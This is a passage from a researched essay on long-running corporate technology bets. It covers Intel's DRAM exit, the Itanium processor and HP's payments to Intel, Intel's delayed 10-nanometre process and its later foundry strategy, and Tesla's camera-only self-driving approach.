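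Grove's memoir credits the planners with shifting capacity while senior managers were still arguing. The conversation still mattered, because a rule that ranks products can shrink one to a single factory, but managers still have to close the business, tell its customers and move its researchers to other work. Most American chipmakers also left DRAM in 1985, and there is no reason to think they all had Intel's rule. The rule probably does less to explain Intel's exit than to explain why the company had a stronger business ready to take over.

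### A processor to replace x86

According to TechPowerUp, Intel conceived Itanium's design, IA-64, to replace the 32-bit version of x86, the family of processors in most personal computers. *The Fab visualizations*, an online history of the chip business, reports that HP's chief processor architects brought Intel the idea in November 1993. HP wanted a successor to PA-RISC, the processor in its high-end servers. Both firms wanted 64-bit chips, because a 32-bit address can label only 2³² bytes of memory, about 4 gigabytes, and large databases needed more. Intel also stood to gain a design that Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which made its own x86 chips, had no right to copy.

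A processor runs faster if it carries out several instructions at once, but it can do this only when none of them depends on another's result. In most fast processors of the 1990s, circuits on the chip identified independent instructions and reordered them as the program ran. Itanium's designers moved most of this work to the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. The compiler arranged instructions in groups of three and marked which could run together. The chip then needed less circuitry for sorting instructions, which left more room for calculation circuits.

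However, a compiler works before the program runs, when some of the information it needs is not yet available. For example, a program may fetch a number, add one to it, and then do an unrelated multiplication. The number arrives within a few ticks of the processor's clock if it is already on the chip, but may take hundreds if it is in main memory. A chip that reorders instructions can do the multiplication while it waits. Itanium followed the compiler's order, so the addition could hold up everything after it. Compilers could reduce such delays by guessing, but they did better on predictable scientific calculations than on everyday server software. The need for special compilers also limited how much software ran well on the chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Itanium Waves Goodbye As Intel Delivers Last Shipments* explains.

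The market research firm IDC forecast in 1997 that sales of Itanium servers would reach $38 billion in 2001. The first chip went on sale only in mid-2001. By September 2007, HP, by far the largest seller, had sold $9 billion worth in total, less than a quarter of what IDC had expected the whole industry to sell in a single year.

AMD extended x86 to 64 bits, so its Opteron processor of 2003 could run old 32-bit programs at full speed as well as new 64-bit ones. Intel had kept its own x86 chips at 32 bits and left 64-bit work to Itanium, but in February 2004 it announced that it would adopt an extension compatible with AMD's. Most customers no longer had their main reason to move to Itanium, and Intel itself was now selling an alternative to it.

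Even so, in December 2004 Intel agreed to hire HP's Itanium design team in Colorado and take over all design of the processor, which it described as strengthening its investment (Intel, 2004). An analyst quoted in Internet News' *HP Exits Future Itanium Design* thought Itanium clearly had ten years left and would become more of a standard in high-end systems. Itanium lasted more than sixteen years, but companies gradually stopped building systems with it until only HP's successor was left.

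### Hewlett-Packard pays to continue

Most of what outsiders know about the next decade comes from a lawsuit. In March 2011 the database company Oracle announced that it would write no new software for Itanium. HP sued, and Oracle released HP's internal emails to show that the chip had been dying for years. Oracle stood to benefit from that conclusion because in 2010 it had bought Sun Microsystems, one of HP's rivals in servers.

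MacSurfer's *Oracle Drops New Documents in Itanium Trial, and They're Juicy* summarizes the emails and meeting notes. In August 2007 Martin Fink, who later ran HP's high-end server business, wrote that Intel had "dropped a bomb on us" by talking of cancelling a future Itanium chip. When the two companies' chief executives met in September, Intel's Paul Otellini said that Intel could not go on losing money on the product. HP's Mark Hurd replied that it would be hard to walk away from customers who had bought $9 billion worth of servers. They agreed to move gradually to Xeon, Intel's x86 server chip, and to continue Itanium until 2013.

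Intel sent its terms in November. HP would pay 488 million dollars over five years, plus an annual "true up" to cover any gap between Intel's costs and what HP had already paid. Intel would stop losing money and act as a contract manufacturer. *Oracle Releases Documents in Court Case With HP Over Itanium* (Burt, 2012) reports that when a colleague asked in 2009 what would happen if HP refused to pay, Fink expected Intel to shut down the next two chips and "have a round of high-fives".

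Oracle's complaint alleged that HP agreed in 2008 to pay Intel 440 million dollars over five years, and in October 2010 to pay at least 250 million more for three further years, according to CRN's *Oracle Details Alleged HP Payments To Keep Itanium Alive*. The total is at least 690 million. The first sum fits the 88 million a year given in eWeek's *Oracle Fraud Claim vs. HP in Itanium Case Rejected by Judge*. Burt's 488 million appears to be the 2007 proposal, not the signed price. HotHardware's *Judge Dismisses Oracle Fraud Claim* describes HP as paying 690 million "since 2008", but much of that was still due in early 2012 because the second agreement ran to 2017, according to APH Networks' *HP Paid Intel $690 Million to Keep Itanium Alive* (2012). HP made these payments on top of the price of the chips, according to MacSurfer's *Filing*.

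The appeal court's opinion, in Justia's *Hewlett-Packard Co. v. Oracle Corp* (2021), confirms that HP made a multi-year commitment to pay Intel for development, though its account of the facts does not give the sum. It also explains why HP was willing to pay, since the Itanium line earned HP more than $2 billion in profit in 2010. A bill of $690 million spread over eight years is about $86 million a year, or roughly 4 percent of that profit. One extra year of profit at the 2010 level would have covered the whole bill almost three times.

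Oracle argued that HP had hidden the truth about Itanium's future from customers. Oracle alleged in its complaint that HP's own staff had called the plan for future chips "more an illusion than of technical significance", and that HP had persuaded Intel to split one chip into two releases to make the plan look longer. A judge dismissed Oracle's fraud claim in 2012, and in 2016 a jury rejected its claim that HP had misled the market. The jury awarded HP $3.014 billion because Oracle had broken a promise to keep supplying its software, and the appeal court upheld the award in June 2021.

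Customers still had good reason to want to know about HP's payments. When Oracle withdrew in 2011, Intel replied that several generations of chips were on schedule. This was accurate, but Intel did not disclose that HP was paying for them. In November 2012 Intel (2012) promised a "more sustainable path" for Itanium along with a new model. The next and last model, Kittson, arrived in 2017 and was the 2012 design running at a higher clock speed, according to AnandTech's *Intel to Discontinue Itanium 9700 ‘Kittson’ Processor, the Last of the Itaniums*. Oracle was right that development was running down, though the product lasted ten years after Oracle's announcement.

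Intel's formal notice, reported in early 2019, set 30 January 2020 as the deadline for Itanium orders and 29 July 2021 as the date of the last shipment (The Register, 2019). Tom's Hardware confirmed the final deliveries that summer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had taken over HP's server business, was by then the only customer and planned to support its systems until the end of 2025.

### What differed

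Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity had shrunk its DRAM business, but it could not do the same to Itanium. DRAM used a great many wafers, so planners could reduce it month by month. Itanium used few, and much of its cost was the engineers who designed each generation. A senior executive had to decide to stop funding their work, just as Moore and Grove had to stop the one-megabit chip. The rule might even have favoured Itanium, since a server processor with no direct copies was expected to earn high margins. *The Fab visualizations* argues that by Otellini's time Intel preferred high margins out of habit, and connects this preference with both the Itanium bet and Intel's refusal to make chips for the iPhone. A rule that moves capacity out of a declining product can also keep capacity from a new product whose margins are still low.

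Intel had a growing alternative to both memory chips and Itanium. In the 1980s it did not hold back microprocessors to protect memory, but two decades later it held back x86 by reserving 64-bit computing for Itanium, until AMD released 64-bit x86 chips. After 2004 Intel was ready to move to Xeon, but HP had no alternative to Itanium because its Unix operating system, HP-UX, ran only on that chip. Oracle alleged that HP had dropped a plan to move HP-UX to Xeon for fear that software companies would not follow. One HP executive wrote that without Itanium the company would be "strategically screwed".

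HP's payments also make it hard to call Intel's later persistence escalation. If HP covered the losses, Intel gave up only what its engineers could have earned on other chips. In return it kept its reputation for delivering promised products and a large customer for its other processors. Intel had some reason to worry about losing HP, which it suspected in 2007 of building a server around a competitor's chip. Continuing can be rational for a firm that is paid to do so, even if it would never fund the same work itself. But the payments remove the losses that would otherwise push the firm to stop, and they make a product's survival poor evidence that its maker believes in it.

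The payments do not explain why Intel continued with Itanium from 2004 to 2007, when it had adopted the rival method, had taken on more Itanium engineers and was losing money. Escalation could explain that period, but so could entrenchment, because HP and others had moved customers to Itanium because of Intel's plans. The emails begin too late to show which mattered more. *Itanium Zombie Claims Another Victim* (O'Callahan, 2016) argues that Intel's near-monopoly in x86 let it withstand the failure, while partners such as HP and the computer maker SGI suffered a lot more. Memory, by contrast, had put Intel's own survival in doubt in 1985 and 1986, and nobody outside the firm was offering to pay for another generation of DRAM.

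## Why was Intel's 10-nanometre process years late, and what did Intel change?

Intel planned to sell its first 10-nanometre processors in the second half of 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. Abandoning this bet would have been much harder than leaving memory chips or Itanium, because nearly every product Intel sold depended on its own factories. Intel finished the process, then changed how it spends on factories, how it develops new processes and what it tells investors about when it might stop developing them.

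### How a factory prints a chip

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area, which usually makes chips cheaper, faster or more power-efficient. Chipmakers once named nodes after the size of a transistor part, but names such as "10-nanometre" are now only labels. The finest wires in Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, repeat every 36 nanometres.

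Factories make these patterns by lithography. They coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light onto it through a patterned mask, wash away part of the film and etch the pattern into the material underneath. They do this for dozens of layers. In a single exposure, the lines can repeat no more closely than

λ / (2 × NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. The machines Intel used had a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of 193 / 2.7, or about 71 nanometres. In practice chipmakers stop at about 76.

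To print finer lines, a factory has to build up one layer in several passes, which engineers call multipatterning. It can print every second line, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two lines where there was one, or four if the process is repeated. The factory then needs more exposures to cut the lines to length.

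Every exposure takes time and money, and it can add a speck of dirt or land a few nanometres out of place. Suppose each exposure leaves 99 percent of chips undamaged. If a chip has ten fine layers and each takes one exposure, about 90 percent of the chips survive (0.99¹⁰). If each layer takes five, about 61 percent do (0.99⁵⁰). Each working chip then costs about 50 percent more, before counting the price of the forty extra exposures.

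Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so one exposure can replace several. The Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells EUV machines, needed many years to make them fast and reliable enough for mass production.

### What Intel chose, and when it arrived

Intel set out to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as it had at 14 nanometres, whereas a new node had traditionally doubled the number. It did so without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Some wires had to repeat every 36 nanometres, and double patterning could only reduce the spacing from 76 nanometres to 38, so Intel had to use quadruple patterning. Some features needed four, five or six passes, according to Brian Krzanich, then chief executive. Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the finest wires, because copper needs a lining that fills too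 much of a very thin wire. It moved one of each transistor's electrical contacts directly on top of the transistor, which saves space but leaves little room for misalignment.

From 1999 to 2011, Intel began production on a new node every two years, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). The 14-nanometre node took three years, and the 10-nanometre node took five. Intel delayed 10-nanometre production several times and released improved 14-nanometre chips during each delay.

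| When Intel announced it | Promise for 10 nanometres | 14-nanometre chips that filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | First processors in the second half of 2016 | |
| July 2015 | Volume production in the second half of 2017 | Kaby Lake |
| December 2017 | First shipments in early 2018 | Coffee Lake |
| April 2018 | Volume production in 2019, not late 2018 | Whiskey Lake, Cascade Lake |

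In January 2018 Intel said it was shipping 10-nanometre processors in small numbers, but it would not tell reporters who was buying them. SemiAccurate, a trade site that has long criticised Intel, called the shipment a publicity stunt. It reported that the early yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was below 10% even when partly working chips were counted. Outsiders learn less when a firm meets a milestone this way than when it openly misses one. In April Krzanich said yields were improving but "the rate of improvement is slower than we anticipated". Laptop chips reached volume production in 2019, and the first mainstream server chips followed in 2021.

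After the first delay, Intel lost some of its lead over Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms, and after the 2018 delay it lost the rest. TSMC began volume production that year on a 7-nanometre process about as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre one. By 2019 AMD, which designs its own processors and pays TSMC to make them, was selling 7-nanometre desktop and server chips, while Intel's were still at 14 nanometres. AMD's share of the server market rose from almost nothing in 2017 to more than a quarter by 2025.

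In July 2020 Intel said that its next process, 7-nanometre, was late too, by a full year. Bob Swan, the new chief executive, blamed a defect that Intel had traced and saw "no fundamental roadblocks". He also said that Intel might make the chips in "our fabs or somebody else's", a possibility that *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* (Pressman, 2020) called unprecedented. Intel's shares fell 10 percent in after-hours trading and AMD's rose 7 percent. Apple had announced a month earlier that it would stop using Intel's processors in its computers. Even so, Intel's revenue for the quarter rose 20 percent to $19.7 billion, so its sales gave little warning of a technical problem that had lasted five years.

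### Four explanations for the delay

Intel could hardly have used EUV for a process it had planned for 2016, although many critics say that refusing the technology was its mistake. Intel's executives said in 2018 that EUV would not be ready for mass production even in 2019, and TSMC first used it in volume that year. A chipmaker could also do without EUV. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used 193-nanometre light throughout, and its finest wires repeated every 40 nanometres, just far enough apart for doubling to work. Intel's own 7-nanometre process used EUV and was also late.

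The criticism is stronger against Intel's later decisions. Leaving EUV out was reasonable in 2013 or 2014, but by 2018 the delay had pushed 10 nanometres into the year EUV entered mass production, so the original reason for leaving it out was weakening. However, adding EUV at that stage would have meant redoing much of the process and probably the chips Intel had designed for it. This entrenchment made finishing the old method cheaper than it looks in hindsight.

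Accounts of when Intel first bought EUV machines conflict, mostly because they refer to different events. Intel invested in ASML in 2012, partly to speed up EUV. In April 2015 ASML announced that an American customer would take at least 15 machines, and the industry widely assumed that the customer was Intel. SemiAccurate reported in early 2019 that Intel had installed many EUV machines in two factories for its 7-nanometre process. Intel began volume production with EUV in 2023. It had planned to use the technology for the node after 10 nanometres.

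The density target explains more of the delay. Krzanich blamed the yield problems on high density and the multipatterning it required, and the comparison with TSMC's slightly wider wires is consistent with that. The target, a 2.7-fold increase in density, was also hard to loosen, because doing so would have changed the size of every part Intel's designers were using.

Intel later concluded that it had made too many big bets on new techniques at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025). If a process needs four new techniques and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, all four will be ready only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If each also has a fallback that is just as likely to work, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and all four do so about 85 percent of the time. Real techniques are not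 independent, which adds a further risk of delay because engineers may take months to find out which of several new features caused a wafer to fail.

Other critics blame management. In *Intel's Pearl Harbor Moment*, Nenni (2025), who runs SemiWiki, printed an AI tool's list of reasons for Intel's failure, including the density target, the late move to EUV and tens of billions of dollars in share buybacks. Nenni dismissed all of these as symptoms and blamed complacency, quoting the senior Intel engineer Mark Bohr, who said in 2012 that chip designers and the factories they hired "won't be able to follow where Intel is going". The remark is very confident, but it doesn't show that this confidence delayed the process. Critics who blame the buybacks have produced little evidence that the 10-nanometre team was short of money. More money might have paid for a useful second process developed in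 parallel, if Intel had chosen to develop one.

The best-supported explanations for the delay are therefore the density target and the number of changes Intel made at once. The two are closely related, since Intel adopted most of the new techniques to reach the target. Complacency may explain why it set such a target without a fallback.

SemiAccurate argued at the time that Intel should kill the process and move its engineers to 7 nanometres. Intel's 2017 projections supported this, because they showed the first version of 10 nanometres running slower than the existing 14-nanometre process and only the third, due in 2020, running faster. By SemiAccurate's count, Intel had already taken three of four planned factories away from 10 nanometres, which would leave about a quarter of the intended output. That is a substantial retreat from the process, though Intel never announced one. The argument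 for finishing 10 nanometres was that engineers would have to solve some of the same problems at 7 nanometres anyway. That argument looks better now than it did in 2019. Intel's first processors made on the 7-nanometre process, by then renamed Intel 4, went on sale only in December 2023, and if Intel had skipped 10 nanometres it would have been selling 14-nanometre chips until then.

### Gelsinger's plan

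Pat Gelsinger, an engineer who had spent 30 years at Intel, returned as chief executive in 2021. He planned a rapid series of new nodes, ending with 18A, to put Intel ahead of TSMC and Samsung. The plan also called for new factories in the United States and Europe and for Intel to become a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Intel needed the outside orders because each new node costs more to develop and equip. But many potential customers competed with Intel and did not want to hand over their designs.

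Meyer (2024), in *How Intel's unresolved identity crisis ended a star CEO's career*, describes how Gelsinger financed this. Intel and Brookfield Asset Management agreed to invest up to $30 billion together in Arizona factories, and Apollo Global Management put $11 billion into one in Ireland. Brookfield and Apollo each took 49 percent of a joint venture with Intel. The US government promised up to $7.86 billion, which Intel would forfeit if it spun off the foundry and lost control of it. The deals brought in cash and made the plan harder to reverse. Claus Aasholm, an analyst, told Meyer that Intel could not sell the foundry because the two investors depended on Intel making its own products in the factories.

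Intel's engineers, meanwhile, had stopped putting every untested idea into one process. The 18A generation has two large changes. One is a new transistor whose gate, the part that switches it on and off, surrounds the channel that carries the current. The other is backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the back of the chip so that they no longer take up space needed for signal wires. Intel built an internal trial process with backside power and the older transistors. If the trial had failed, the engineers would have known that the new transistors were not the cause. The trial went well, and Intel combined the two changes.

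Intel has a backup lithography method for its next node, 14A. ASML's newest EUV machines have a higher numerical aperture, 0.55 against 0.33, and cost roughly $400 million each. The formula above gives them a limit of about 12 nanometres in one exposure, against about 20 for the older machines. Intel said in 2025 that on the few layers where it wanted a "high-NA" machine, it could get the same result with three exposures on an older one, in about 40 process steps. The design rules, which limit how closely customers may place the parts of a chip, are the same for both methods, so customers would not have to redesign anything if Intel switched. Intel also said that the two methods had equal yields, but it released no figures that outsiders could check.

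Multipatterning was Intel's only route at 10 nanometres and is its fallback at 14A. Keeping a fallback costs money because engineers must develop both routes and test them against each other. It also limits what Intel can gain from the new machines, since a design that must work on the older ones cannot use the finest lines the new ones can print.

### The removal of Gelsinger and a public stopping rule

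According to press reports, Intel's board forced Gelsinger out at the start of December 2024, though the company called it a retirement. Intel had just reported a record quarterly loss of $16.6 billion. The foundry accounted for $5.8 billion of that, partly because it wrote down older factory equipment. Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to use 18A, but for far too few chips to sustain the business.

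Critics of the plan disagreed about what was wrong with it. Four former directors argued that a foundry inside Intel "has little chance of success" because Intel had never shown it could run one and customers did not trust the company. Christopher Danely, an analyst at Citi, also wanted Intel to leave the foundry business but thought Gelsinger was the best person to repair its manufacturing. Danely judged that Intel had been almost two years behind TSMC when Gelsinger arrived and would catch up by the end of 2025.

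Lip-Bu Tan, a former director, took over Intel in early 2025 and kept the 18A process but cut spending. TrendForce's *Intel Earnings Call Bombshell* (2025) reported that Intel cancelled plants in Germany and Poland, delayed one in Ohio again and set out to reduce its workforce to about 75,000. In a note to staff quoted by Design & Reuse, Tan wrote that the company had invested "too much, too soon" and promised no more blank cheques.

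In July 2025 Intel told investors in a regulatory filing that without a significant outside customer it "may pause or discontinue our pursuit of Intel 14A and successor nodes". It also said it had not yet won such a customer for any node, according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. Tan explained, in remarks quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025), that Intel's own products could pay for every node up to 18A, but 14A needs so much capital that it also requires an outside customer. He added on an earnings call that Intel would spend nothing on 14A capacity until it saw the yield and firm orders, CRN reported.

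This is a public stopping rule, and Intel had published nothing like it for 10 nanometres. The rule is loose, because Intel gives no date in the filing, does not define "significant" and says only that it "may" stop. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The promise about capital spending is stricter and amounts to staged funding.

By April 2026, Intel had changed the wording of the condition. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) called for "sufficient committed demand", and the company counted its own future products towards this along with potential outside customers. Tan had mentioned internal orders from the beginning, so this may be a clarification. Still, Intel decides what its own products will use, so it can partly satisfy the condition by itself, which makes the condition easier to meet. Adner and Levinthal's warning about managers who renegotiate the criteria for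 ending a project applies here.

A public threat to stop may also affect the result. Chip designers choose a process years before production, and some will avoid one that its maker might cancel. Other parties, including the US government, may help to keep it alive. The government and the Japanese investor SoftBank both bought shares in Intel within weeks of the filing, though this does not prove that the warning persuaded them. Tesla has signed up for 14A, according to TweakTown's *Intel's 18A-P process node is now in risk production*, but Intel has not said whether that meets the condition. Intel expects trial production in 2028 and volume production in 2029 (TrendForce, 2026), so most of the spending that the rule governs is still ahead.

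### The position in late 2026

When Tan arrived, yields on the 18A process were low and unpredictable, and he considered reserving it for Intel's own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Intel began volume production in the second half of 2025, the year it had promised. That October David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, said that yields were good enough to supply customers but not to earn a proper margin, SemiWiki reported. By March 2026 Tan had decided to offer 18A to outside customers. In May he said that yields were improving by 7 to 8 percent a month, and in November that they had reached 70 percent (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*).

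KeyBanc, an investment bank, had put the figure at 85 percent in July, according to TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026). The two numbers need not conflict, because yield depends on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random and 70 percent of chips of a given area have none, then 85 percent of chips a little under half that area will have none, and only 24 percent of chips four times as large (0.7⁴). Tan did not say which chip his figure described, or whether it included every working chip or only those fast enough to sell at full price.

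By September 2026, Intel was also using high-NA machines in volume production, for selected layers of some 18A laptop processors. Intel and its supplier had processed more than a million wafers on them, including test and research wafers, and reported that these layers performed at least as well as layers made on older machines (ASML, 2026). Intel had planned to rely on the new machines for 18A, but then designed the process to work without them, so it could introduce them when they were ready.

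Outside customers are harder to count. On 18 November Tan announced the first one for 18A, which Intel did not name. Intel's chief technology officer later said the customer would use an improved version, 18A-P. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs. Microsoft and Amazon had supposedly signed up in 2024. KeyBanc also reported in July that Intel had orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI, which would be odd if the first customer signed only in November.

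Intel's foundry still loses money, though less each quarter. It lost $2.4 billion on sales of $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.1 billion on sales of $5.8 billion in the second (Lapedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, 2026). In the third quarter it lost $1.9 billion on sales of $6.7 billion (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). The loss has fallen from 44 cents per dollar of sales to 28. Most of those sales are to other parts of Intel, at prices that Intel sets, so the trend is better evidence about costs than about outside demand. Intel's shares fell by as much as 30 percent the day after the third-quarter results (Europa Press, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*, 2026).

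Intel could still develop a leading process in 2024. The process was late but sound, though outsiders could not easily distinguish this from failure. Danely's forecast for the end of 2025 was about a year too optimistic on yields. One unnamed customer and a run of losses do not refute the former directors' separate claim that Intel could not run a foundry for other companies.

It has become less clear that Gelsinger built too much too soon. Tan described the factories as underused in July 2025 and decided to add little 18A capacity in 2026. In October 2026 he called increasing supply an immediate priority, because Intel could not meet demand for its server processors (Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026)). Waiting for orders before building protects a firm from empty factories, but the firm loses sales when demand rises quickly.

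None of this shows that the board was wrong to remove Gelsinger. It had to decide on what it knew in December 2024, when Intel was losing money at a record rate and had few outside orders. Intel (2024) had publicised that the first 18A chips started up and ran operating systems that summer, but the directors could also see the yields, which were probably poor. If they acted because they thought the process was failing, they were mistaken. But 18A's recovery does not count against them if they acted because the factories were costing more than Intel could afford. Their new chief executive, Tan, kept the process and cut construction, which fits that reason better. Gelsinger chose the process and Tan raised its yield, and nobody can say how far it would have come by now under either of them alone.

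## Is Tesla's camera-only approach a failing bet?

Tesla is very late in delivering on its camera-only bet, but the evidence so far does not show that the bet is failing. The company has told buyers since 2016 that its cars would drive themselves without lidar, and since 2021 it has also gone without radar. By late 2026 its taxis were carrying passengers in Texas with no driver, though not through the night, and no private owner could yet let a Tesla drive unsupervised. Tesla's bet is harder to judge than Intel's 10-nanometre process, which Intel could assess by counting the chips that worked. Tesla has to show that accidents are rare, which takes millions of miles of driving and crash reports that outsiders can read.

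### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. That is enough for software to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but the camera does not measure distance. An adult 1.7 metres tall standing 50 metres away might appear 34 pixels tall in the image, and so would a child 1.2 metres tall at 35 metres. To work out how far away the person is, the software has to recognise whether it is a child or an adult, or compare several images taken as the car moves.

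Lidar measures distance directly, from the time its laser pulse takes to return:

distance = (speed of light × time) / 2.

A lidar pulse that returns after 333 billionths of a second has hit something 50 metres away, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by only 15 centimetres. Radar does the same with radio waves. It gives a much coarser picture, but it also measures speed and can detect a metal object through dust that blocks cameras and lidar.

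Tesla uses eight cameras, while most self-driving companies combine cameras with lidar and radar. The newest cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's first argument was cost. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a Waymo in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025) quotes a 2024 estimate that the sensors alone cost $12,700 for an older Waymo model and $400 for a Tesla.

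That gap matters more for private cars than for taxis. An extra $12,300 in each of 4 million private cars comes to $49 billion. On a taxi that drives 250,000 miles in its life, the same equipment costs about 5 cents a mile. Lidar has also become cheaper. A unit cost about $75,000 when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first called the technology too expensive, and some units for private cars now cost $200 to $500. Those are simpler than the units on a Waymo, but Tesla now saves less by leaving lidar out, whether or not its method works.

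The second argument is that Tesla has more driving data. Miller writes that by 2019 Tesla had collected more than a billion miles of driving from customers' cars, against about 10 million for Waymo. Koopman explains in *To Lidar or Not To Lidar* how this data connects Tesla's choice of sensors to its software. Tesla can afford a huge fleet because the sensors are cheap and customers pay for the cars. The fleet produces far more video than people could label by hand, so Tesla uses end-to-end learning, which means training one large network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands.

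Koopman doubts that Tesla's miles of driving data will be enough. An end-to-end system needs more data than one built from separate parts, because its engineers may know that the car stopped but not whether it stopped for the pedestrian or the red light. Safety also depends mostly on rare events. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car must be able to handle a deadly situation that comes up only once in a million miles. Koopman, writing before Tesla had any driverless taxis, thought the company was still many years from success.

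Musk's third argument is that extra sensors can contradict the cameras, and the car's software then has to choose between them. Suppose cameras miss one pedestrian in 10,000, lidar misses one in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a person will miss one in 10 million. But it will also brake for every false alarm from either sensor. If cameras produce one every 10,000 miles and lidar one every 1,000, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 900 miles, and the driver behind may not expect it.

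The usual answer is to weight each reading by how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions. With the right weights, an extra sensor cannot make the car's estimate worse, because the software could always give it a weight of zero. Finding the right weights is hard, but engineers have made progress for two decades. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entrant, which had cameras, lidar and radar, went 7.4 miles. A year later Stanford's car finished a 132-mile course with the same kinds of sensor. Miller credits software that combined the sensors' readings into one consistent picture.

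### Darkness, glare and the missing check

Lidar and radar emit their own signal, while a camera depends on sunlight, street lamps or headlights. A grey animal on grey asphalt at night reflects about as much light as the road around it, so there may be no visible edge for the software to find. Low sun overexposes the image.

A car with only cameras also has no independent check on them, so if its network misses a person, no other sensor can detect that person. At a Google event in 2025, Waymo showed its lidar detecting a pedestrian whom the camera could not see in a Phoenix dust storm. Waymo chose that example to make its case, but nobody disputes the physics. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo says that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early", however much data engineers add. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo also calls the plan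 to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is Tesla's main rival, and outsiders cannot test Dolgov's claim without Tesla's data.

The evidence from accidents is mixed. Miller cites two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the sides of white trailers. But Tesla still fitted radar in those years, and it did not prevent the crashes. A more relevant crash happened in Arizona in November 2023, when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced system, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian at highway speed. Video suggests that the sun had blinded the camera. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into that crash and three others in poor visibility. By October 2026 the investigation covered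 3.2 million cars.

Lidar does not prevent every such accident either. A Waymo killed a cat called Kit-Kat late one night in 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题*, 2026).

### Ten years of dates

In October 2016 Tesla began saying on its website that every new car had the hardware needed for full self-driving. At an investor event in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued that roads, signs and signals are designed for eyes. Two years later Tesla removed radar from its cars. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) links that decision to Robotaxi's current trouble at night. Tesla later dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors too.

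Musk has also promised many launch dates for robotaxis (self-driving taxis). Electrek (2025), a news site that often criticises Tesla, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) list several of them.

| When Musk or Tesla said it | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None; a small service with safety monitors began in June 2025 |
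| Mid-2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Austin and San Francisco, with Tesla employees in the cars |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | The same two |
| December 2025 | No safety monitors in Austin within three weeks | Monitors on nearly every mile until late January 2026 |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

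In December 2025, with monitors still in every car, Musk called unsupervised driving "pretty much solved", according to Asianet Newsable. His forecasts have been years too optimistic, which is good reason to discount the next one heavily. But the missed dates don't by themselves show that the camera-only method is failing, since Waymo also took many years to reach its first driverless passengers, with lidar on every car.

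### What Tesla did change

Tesla gave up other core choices during the same period. Its early software used neural networks to recognise objects and hand-written code to decide how the car should respond. Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced some 300,000 lines of that code with a network trained on video. Tesla had also designed its own chips for Dojo, a supercomputer for training these networks. In August 2025 it disbanded the Dojo team, and Musk called the second generation "an evolutionary dead end". In January 2026 he said work would restart on a third generation.

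Tesla also changed how it introduces its taxi service. It originally planned a car that could drive anywhere as soon as the software was ready, without the detailed maps and city-by-city launches that its rivals used. Its taxis now run in a limited number of cities, within set boundaries and hours. Tesla adopted this approach, which is much closer to Waymo's, without announcing a change of plan.

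Tesla's camera-only approach is the choice that lasted. Tesla has not published its internal discussions, so any account of why is inference. The simplest explanation is that Musk and the engineers still think they are right, and the driverless miles Tesla has logged since January give them some reason to.

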